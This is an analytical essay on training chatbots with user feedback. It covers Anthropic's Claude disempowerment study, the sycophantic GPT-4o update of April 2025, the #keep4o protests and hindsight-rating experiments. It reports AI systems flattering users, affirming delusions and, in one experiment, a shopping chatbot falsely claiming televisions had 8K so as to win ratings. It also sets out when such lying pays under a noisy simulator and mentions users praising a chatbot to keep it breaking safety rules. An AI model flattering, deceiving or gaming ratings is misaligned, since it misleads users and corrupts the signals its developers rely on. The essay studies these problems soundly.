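Participants in these experiments gave their ratings at the end of a conversation or task. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people reported whether they were willing to apologize and whether they would use the chatbot again, but the researchers did not follow up with them afterward. Some may have reconciled with the other person the next day and decided that the chatbot had given them bad advice. Others may have been glad that it stopped them from apologizing for something that wasn't their fault.

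People who rate a chatbot's support right away also can't take into account any effects that appear later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies, one lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic chatbots gave people immediate emotional support but also changed how they approached their closest relationships.

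## Thumbs-up clicks and regenerations in logs of deployed chatbots

Unlike most of these experiments, developers' records of ordinary use include some people who acted on an answer and later returned to the same conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched such records from Claude for conversations that could lead people away from the facts or from their own values, and checked how users had rated them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a developer's study of its own product.

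### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions conflict with his values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting the economy ahead of the environment, or write a public comment for him that misstates his view. Deferring to someone else doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, nor does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

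A transcript rarely shows what a person values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if Claude told a user that he was right about a government plot, and the potential for distorted value judgments as moderate if a user regularly asked Claude whether she was a good person. They looked separately for signs of *actualized* distortion, such as a user's regret over a message that Claude had written for him.

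One version of Claude filtered out purely technical conversations, and another graded the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient for a four-level scale, especially since the comparison of ratings depends on distinguishing "mild" from "moderate".

Severe potential for distortion was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude found signs that distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of all conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions,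 but found none for value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

### Ratings before and after regret

The ratings came from a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The *positivity rate*, the share of these clicks that were thumbs-up, was 79.8% overall.

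Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs had a higher positivity rate than this baseline, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgments or actions. The rate was substantially below the baseline when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately and written something like "it wasn't me". The rate stayed above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief.

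Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not follow anyone from approval to regret, so the first two results only suggest that momentary approval disappears once people see the consequences. Low ratings were also almost guaranteed, because Claude often recognized a distorted action by the user's expression of regret. People who sent a drafted message and were glad of it would not be in that group, so the figures don't show how often approval disappears. The result for value judgments may be based on very few cases, since Claude had found none in the larger sample.

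Timing may explain part of the higher rating for potentially distorting conversations. The monthly positivity rate averaged 77% up to April 2025 and 83% from May onward, and these conversations also became more common after May. Sharma and colleagues compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. If these conversations had been twice as common in the later months, and users had liked them no better than any others, their positivity rate would still have been about 80.7%, almost a percentage point above the baseline.

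Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating applied to a whole conversation, so nobody can tell which answer pleased the user. They also had no record of how the same user would have rated a different answer. Experiments such as those of Cheng and colleagues make that comparison by varying whether the answer agrees with the user, and their results are consistent with the pattern in the logs. The logs show that the pattern also occurs among people with real problems who were not taking part in a study.

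These users may also have been getting what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. People hand decisions to doctors and lawyers without losing control of their lives, and an exhausted person may reasonably want someone else to choose. The conversations with only the potential for distortion must include many such cases.

### Approval that survives a false belief

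The users who adopted false beliefs are the most troubling group. Claude had told some that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, and had agreed with others that they were prophets or divine beings. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses and isolation, yet most of these users kept expressing their beliefs and showed no regret.

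They still approved after acting on the belief, so their approval appears to meet the third test for a click, that the judgment lasts. It fails the second, that the person knows what is at stake, and probably the fourth, because Claude helped produce the belief behind the rating. Reflective endorsement requires understanding as well as time. If the chatbot had convinced the tenant that her landlord was persecuting her, she would have taken his angry reply to her letter as proof and might have thanked the chatbot for the warning.

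Lasting approval is evidence of good advice only if bad advice is less likely to keep people's approval. Suppose that 90% of people who got good advice still approve of it a month later, compared with 30% of those who got bad advice. Continued approval then triples the odds that the advice was good. But if the bad advice also leads people to misread its results, 90% of them may still approve as well, and continued approval doesn't change the odds.

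This group is biased toward satisfied users, because Claude identified people who had adopted a belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users are more likely to make. Claude also judged which beliefs were false from the transcript alone, and some people who think they are being stalked are right. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but the argument holds as long as some people are sincerely and persistently grateful for being misled, and the case summaries make that hard to doubt.

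### Would a preference model choose these answers?

A preference model trained on such ratings might learn to favor distorting answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was designed to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model judged whether each answer supported the distortion.

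In a *best-of-N* test, a preference model scores N answers and picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the result depends more on which kinds of answers the model scores highly. Suppose each answer to every message has a 30% chance of being disempowering. A model that always scores disempowering answers highest will pick one from four answers with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and from 32 answers almost always. A model that always scores them lowest will pick one from four only if all four are disempowering, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. A model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment will pick one 30% of the time for any N.

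The real preference model came closest to the indifferent one. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it also means that training against this preference model probably wouldn't correct the problem. The test used artificial conversations and provides little evidence about a model trained on thumbs alone.

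The judge's criterion for disempowerment was also debatable. In one conversation, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one in the afternoon and begs the chatbot to decide what to do. The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that ordered the user to eat something and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the choice to the user. The judge counted the first answer as disempowering, though it is hard to see how a firm instruction to eat harms a hungry person. Sharma and colleagues concede that the judge was noisy and sometimes treated answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

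### A tenth of the users, half of the ratings

Anthropic warns that the people who click may not be typical of Claude's users, and that they probably click more on answers that stand out as good or bad. Some people also click far more often than others. Suppose that everyone receives the same number of answers, that 10% of users rate 5% of theirs, and that the other 90% rate 0.5%. The frequent raters' share of all ratings is

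(0.1 × 5%) / (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%) = 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 53%

This matters if the two groups have different tastes. If 65% of the frequent raters and 45% of everyone else prefer a more agreeable chatbot, and both groups rate accordingly, then 47% of users prefer the agreeable chatbot but almost 56% of the ratings favor it. Training on those ratings with the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example would produce a model that gives the agreeable answer about 90% of the time, even though most users prefer the less agreeable chatbot.

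The developer could count each rater once, however often they click. If everyone receives 100 answers a month, 99% of the frequent raters will rate at least one, but only 39% of the others will. Counting each rater once would lower support for the agreeable chatbot to about 49%, which is closer to the truth but still too high. Reweighting the clicks cannot show the developer what people want if they never click.

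Changes in who clicks can also look like changes in quality. The positivity rate for Claude rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and the models may well have improved. But over the same period, software's share of the rated conversations shrank, and signs of vulnerable users became more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people who would have complained about them stop clicking, changing the mix of conversations in the sample.

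A developer can instead ask for ratings at moments it chooses. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach at Chai, an app where people chat with fictional characters and artificial friends. Chai asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars. Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were four stars and 1.6% were one star.

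The rare low ratings were more useful than the common high ones. A person who gives nearly everything four stars tells the developer little about which answers she prefers. Conversations became 9.8% longer when Chai chose responses likely to get at least three stars, but only 1.2% longer, within the margin of error, when it chose those likely to get four.

### What a regeneration can mean

Chai also used regenerations. Irvine and colleagues define the *retry rate* as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once. For training, they treated a response as unsatisfactory if the user regenerated it and satisfactory otherwise.

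Both assumptions are doubtful. A user may regenerate after an error, out of curiosity or for variety. A user who dislikes an answer may complain in words or leave.

Even so, regenerations were informative. Chai trained small reward models to predict users' behavior. For each message, its chatbot wrote several candidate responses and showed the user the one with the highest predicted reward. Over 30 days, Chai compared new users of three such systems with new users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

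| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Aiming to avoid regenerations barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many additional users as aiming for longer conversations did. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' warning about using session length to measure what users want. The result doesn't show that returning users were better off. Chai's stated aim was engagement and entertainment, and Irvine and colleagues did not report asking users whether they were glad they had spent the time.

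The crude labels may have worked because the reward model was used to choose among responses to the same message. If a person would regenerate any response, because her connection is poor or she likes variety, that affects all the candidates about equally. Reasons tied to a response's content do affect the choice, and some of them are bad reasons to change a model. For example, when a user regenerates every response that disagrees with him, his labels train the chatbot to agree.

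### Praise and complaints in words

Users also react in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this *implicit feedback* in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two collections of conversations: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the site that became Arena, and WildChat, from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their logs. They sorted it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, correcting it, and asking for something that was missing.

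In 109 hand-labeled conversations, praise was rare and negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation. In the WildChat conversations, 85 of 86 user messages from the fifth onward contained feedback. A category that covers nearly every message can't measure dissatisfaction well. For example, asking the chatbot to label the y-axis of a chart counts as negative feedback, although the user may be delighted with the chart.

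Praise can also be misleading. For a larger analysis, Liu and colleagues detected feedback with an AI model that was not very reliable. In the hand-labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. The results are therefore tentative, but the requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. In the LMSYS conversations, some users praised it to encourage it to keep breaking its safety rules. Such praise is meant to influence the next answer and may not express an opinion of the last one.

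Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to favor answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. When trained on the LMSYS data, one model stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on MT-bench, which uses short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, a harder test built from real users' requests. The other model rose from 3.1 to 3.9 on MT-bench and hardly changed on WildBench.

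Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite answers to address each complaint, then trained small models on the rewrites. One small model trained on WildChat scored 6.9 on MT-bench with this method, compared with 6.4 when the stronger model wrote new answers without seeing the complaints. On WildBench, however, it scored 23.4 with the rewrites and 28.0 with the new answers. They suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions. GPT-4 judged both tests, so neither result shows whether the original users would have been happier with the answers.

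### Side effects of training on reactions

The choice of feedback signal can change how a chatbot behaves. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They had it write 20 candidate responses and pick the one most likely to produce a given reaction.

When the chatbot picked responses that were likely to get any reply, the share containing something controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share that were unfriendly rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that these responses provoked people into answering. Human judges liked them no better than the originals. When the chatbot instead picked responses likely to get joyful replies of at least five words, controversial responses fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the judges preferred the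 results. Pang and colleagues note, however, that avoiding controversy can also mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

The hearts in Meta's later work had a similar bias toward pleasantness. Han and colleagues found that P[Love], their model for predicting hearts, distinguished poorly between factual and false answers and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. On prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, the violation rate rose from 11.4% in the baseline to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one, despite the separate reward for safety.

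The gains in hearts are also less certain than they seem. The moderate version's 9.7% increase has a 95% confidence interval of less than 1% to almost 19%. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many hearts. If a small group supplied much of the increase, the real uncertainty is larger. The aggressive version's 28% increase is more certain, with an interval of roughly 19% to 37%.

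Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for distortion in conversations about relationships. Neither study measured both hearts and potential for distortion in the same conversations, so it is unknown whether the answers that received the extra hearts also left people misinformed or less able to judge for themselves.

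## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people so heavily that some began to bait it. When a user on X asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal report.

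On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. It published two explanations that week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on May 2, is much more detailed.

### Several changes at once

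The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

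Changes that look harmless alone can do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original rewards score a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, and that each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.08 in favor of flattery. If training starts from an even split and uses the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, the odds of a flattering answer are exp(gap / 0.1), where the gap is the flattering answer's score minus the frank one's.

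| Changes included | Gap | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 12% |
| Any one | −0.12 | 23% |
| Any two | −0.04 | 40% |
| All three | +0.04 | 60% |

A developer that tested each change separately would find the model still mostly frank. The effects of real changes may not simply add together, and OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an article in the Journal, describes a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". According to a passage quoted on ziyunli's blog, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used the preferred ones to train GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science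 or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

The thumbs reward added in April can't account for all of GPT-4o's flattery, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company went back to the March version anyway to keep its gains in math, science and coding.

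### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update and tried a handful of the best on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees said one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in this A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's tests without live users also generally looked good, but none of the ones it required before a launch tracked sycophancy.

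Experienced staff also talk with each new model before release, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the numbers and launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". A week later, it called this the wrong decision. Users' momentary approval had settled a disagreement inside the company about whether to change the model for everyone.

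The choice was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. A few designers had a vague feeling that something was off, while a much larger group of users seemed happy. If OpenAI had sided with the designers, it could have been accused of putting its own taste above its customers'.

Accounts differ on how specific the internal concerns about the update were. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If their account is right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning.

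Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from people who have worked there. The company's explanation for the launch is credible because it is embarrassing to OpenAI and matches the employees' accounts. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked, which goes further than the company's published assessment. OpenAI could test this by training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two versions, but it has not published such a comparison or the results of the A/B test.

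The case shows that users can prefer a version in a trial even though it behaves in a way that its developer rejects within days. It can't show how often this happens, since outsiders heard about this launch only because it went wrong. In other launches, the designers may have disliked a version that users were right to prefer.

### Did the test users agree to the change?

The A/B test meets the criterion of representation better than it meets the other four criteria for treating a reaction as agreement to a value change. If OpenAI chose the participants at random, they represented ChatGPT's users much better than people who volunteer ratings do, and the data on how many users returned each day included people who never rate anything. The participants still didn't represent people who never use ChatGPT.

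The participants also came closer than an ordinary rater to judging a change in the model, because they used the new version for a while. But a person who returns to a chatbot has only decided to use it again. OpenAI doesn't mention telling the participants what it had changed. It expected the effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce the full release in advance either. It could hardly have explained the stakes to the participants, since OpenAI itself wasn't measuring sycophancy.

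It is unknown whether the test participants' approval of HH lasted. The complaints after the release came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been in the test, so the complaints don't show that participants changed their minds. Many may have kept liking HH.

The decision most clearly fails the requirement that the system being judged did not produce the judgment. The dispute was over flattery, which probably raised the scores, as agreement did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

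OpenAI had reason to be wary of treating users' daily return as a sign of approval. In the fall of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more, but it does mean that more visits aren't always a good sign. The results came out in March 2025, a month before the update launched. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and a proposal to suggest breaks during very long sessions made no progress for months.

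### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users who approved of GPT-4o protested publicly under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. A petition to bring the model back soon had almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026).

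The protesters were defending GPT-4o, not the April update, which had lasted less than a week. If the Journal is right about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, much of the model's character came from people's choices between pairs of answers. Some users still valued that character months later and could say why. This is the best evidence in this case that momentary approval can lead a developer to something people endorse on reflection.

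Users gave varied reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it as a tool, for example in a creative business. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the posts with enough text to interpret, about 40% (22,879) gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. The table shows how common each kind of reason was among these posts. A post could count under two headings.

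| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11.4% |

A thumbs-up contains no reason, so even this is a great improvement. But Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, and Lai's came from 381. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go also had little reason to use the hashtag.

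The campaign also overstated the research. Lai found the language of rights in 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts that mentioned the loss of choice indirectly or not at all. The 52% comes from 31 posts, and Lai calls the pattern suggestive. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) claims that this pattern "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable.

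The movement had a better argument about numbers. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The movement objected that most of ChatGPT's users had free accounts and couldn't choose it. If, say, 5% of users had access, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Those users also had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Two percent is still a small minority, but the 0.1% figure includes users without access and is little evidence of which model they would have picked.

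Most protesters wanted the model for their own use, which requires much less agreement from other people than changing everyone's default. In one post Lai quotes, a user asks "to be able to pick who I talk to". A developer can grant that request without treating it as permission to make the default chatbot more like GPT-4o. It may still refuse if it thinks the model is dangerous. People briefed on the retirement told the Journal that OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. The company's public announcement did not give this reason, so users who read only the announcement didn't know one of the main arguments against keeping the model.

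### What attachment does to the argument

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, describes the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, and on this view GPT-4o helped cause the protest.

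Attachment is a reason to examine the protesters' arguments more closely, but it doesn't refute them. A patient who loses a trusted doctor may be upset and also correct that the new one is worse. The test of a reason is whether it holds up when someone without the attachment examines it. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents, and other people could confirm that kind of benefit. A user's claim that no other model understands her is harder to check, since GPT-4o may have made her feel understood by routinely validating her. Many of the reasons in the largest group in Wu's study, trust and relationships, are hard to check for the same reason.

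The hashtag also left out most of those with the worst experiences, so this campaign of satisfied users can't show how the model affected everyone else. By February 2026, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

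User demands that concern a whole model, last for months and give reasons others can dispute are closer to reflective endorsement than clicks are. But they are less representative than a random A/B test, and users' attachment to the model may have influenced them more than momentary flattery influences a click.

### What OpenAI did with feedback afterward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that behavior and personality problems could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates, and said it might let volunteers try some versions early. Under these rules, the testers who found HH slightly off could have blocked its launch.

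The company also promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in how it uses feedback, and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed its use of feedback. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. HH had done well on daily return. Even lasting satisfaction can be misleading, as it was for the Claude users who stayed grateful for false beliefs.

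Competition soon increased the pressure to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals," according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which draws on the Journal's reporting. Futurism took this to mean seeking more engagement even if it led to sycophancy, but the phrase could equally mean using the signals more carefully.

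In November, between the two memos, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as "warmer by default", along with controls for adjusting the tone. The company later said that feedback from a subset of paying users who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor. The controls alone could have given those users a warmer chatbot, but the new default also changed ChatGPT for people who had never asked for more warmth.

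## What people say when asked later or after deliberation

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A thumb button doesn't measure that. One simple way to measure it is to ask people for a second rating once they know how the advice turned out.

### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot has the price and features of three products, such as televisions, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or none.

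In training, an AI model played the customer. One chatbot learned from ratings this model gave at the end of the conversation, and another learned from ratings the model gave after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues scored the decisions separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when a suitable product was available for $300 scored 0.75.

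As the first chatbot was trained, satisfaction rose but the purchase score fell below zero, meaning the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The first chatbot claimed that two of them had it, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told her the truth.

Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in these two ways, half of them with each.

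| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first row would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The immediate ratings were also related to the purchase score for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not detectably for the other. A quick rating can therefore be informative about one chatbot and nearly useless for another that has learned to raise it. A developer that finds good agreement between its thumbs data and later judgments should check again after training on that data.

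The human study was an easy case for hindsight. Participants were shopping for a product with an assigned feature, and they found out in the same session whether the product had it. In other cases, people may rate good advice poorly because of bad luck. If the landlord takes offense at a good letter, for example, the tenant might mark down advice that was sound when she got it.

Simulated outcomes are relevant to the fourth test for a click, which is whether the system being judged produced the judgment. A customer who rates a conversation immediately is partly predicting how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In RLHS, a model that has not seen the conversation generates the outcome, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by being more persuasive.

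This protection doesn't require an accurate simulation, but it does have a limit. Suppose a customer gives 3 points to a chatbot that truthfully says no television has 8K. If it lies and she buys one, she gives 5 points when the simulation shows an 8K picture and 1 when it doesn't. If the simulation wrongly shows 8K with probability p, the lie earns on average

5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

With p = 0.2, the lie earns 1.8 points and honesty still scores higher. Above p = 0.5, lying scores higher again. Training could find the kinds of product that the simulation gets badly wrong, even though it can't make the simulation more error-prone.

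### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Much of what people like about a chatbot can't be checked against a single outcome, so researchers have to follow users for longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model using a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with a particular trait and can be used to adjust that activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each person used one version and rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

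In the first session, people rated the chatbot versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, because ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the others.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth in chatbots. The warm versions still led after a month, so a developer that waited until then would have made the same choice, but with less reason to make the chatbot even warmer. The early ratings were already some evidence against doing so, because moderately warm versions scored higher than the warmest.

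The question asked mattered at least as much as the delay. When people rated how helpful the conversations were, the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.22 points, well within the margin of error, and the gap hardly changed over the month. A developer that asked about helpfulness from the start would have found no reason to prefer a warm version.

People's sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues used as a measure of attachment, was six points higher with the warm versions. It grew over the four weeks with every version, and faster with the warm ones, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less understood. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

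A delay can therefore lower one measure of approval and raise another. People rate the chatbot as less engaging as the novelty fades, but they may become more reluctant to lose it. The campaign for GPT-4o expressed that reluctance. Reliance is also an imperfect sign of approval. People assigned to discuss emotional topics rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful than people who discussed politics did, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. Part of the difference in reliance is to be expected, since a debate about public policy gives people little advice to act on.

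### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 survey answers from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each person wrote two to five sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request (49%), followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

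People meant different things by truthfulness. Some asked for claims that experts agree on, some for every side of an issue, and a few for facts that others might find offensive. A chatbot that satisfied the first group on a contested question could easily disappoint the third. Of those who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

These answers aren't especially reflective. They averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the results "top of mind" preferences. The question wording also suggested some of the answers. It mentioned professional help and storytelling as situations where an AI might behave differently, and many people then made that distinction. Sorting the answers also required judgment, and agreement between two human coders was only 0.49 on a scale where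 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The larger weakness is that the survey didn't make people give up friendliness to get truthfulness, and few people would ask a machine to lie to them. Naveed and Fain contrast the survey with their own results, in which the version that held to accurate answers scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. These ratings are compatible with wanting the truth. Many people in the survey also asked for politeness, and 18% objected to an AI that tries to influence users' opinions. Someone who wants a chatbot to be accurate, be courteous and leave decisions to her could consistently give low marks to one that was accurate but seemed disrespectful.

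Asking a more serious-sounding question doesn't necessarily produce a more considered answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans read AI answers on issues such as abortion and gun control. Right after reading each one, participants said whether they approved of it, whether it was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their view. Their responses to these questions were strongly correlated, so a developer that replaced "Do you like this answer?" with "Is this answer fair?" might learn little more. Wording can still matter, since Kirk and colleagues' participants distinguished between engaging and helpful conversations.

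Stray and colleagues measured momentary approval, so their study provides little evidence about reflection, but it does provide a way to represent people who disagree. They calculate approval separately for each side of an issue and look for an answer that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. When answers gave each side a short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than five percentage points on average. Approval of these answers was also less than 10% lower than approval of one-sided answers that people agreed with. A developer could apply the same rule to judgments that people give a month later, so that a large majority couldn't simply outvote everyone else.

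### When a platform follows stated wishes

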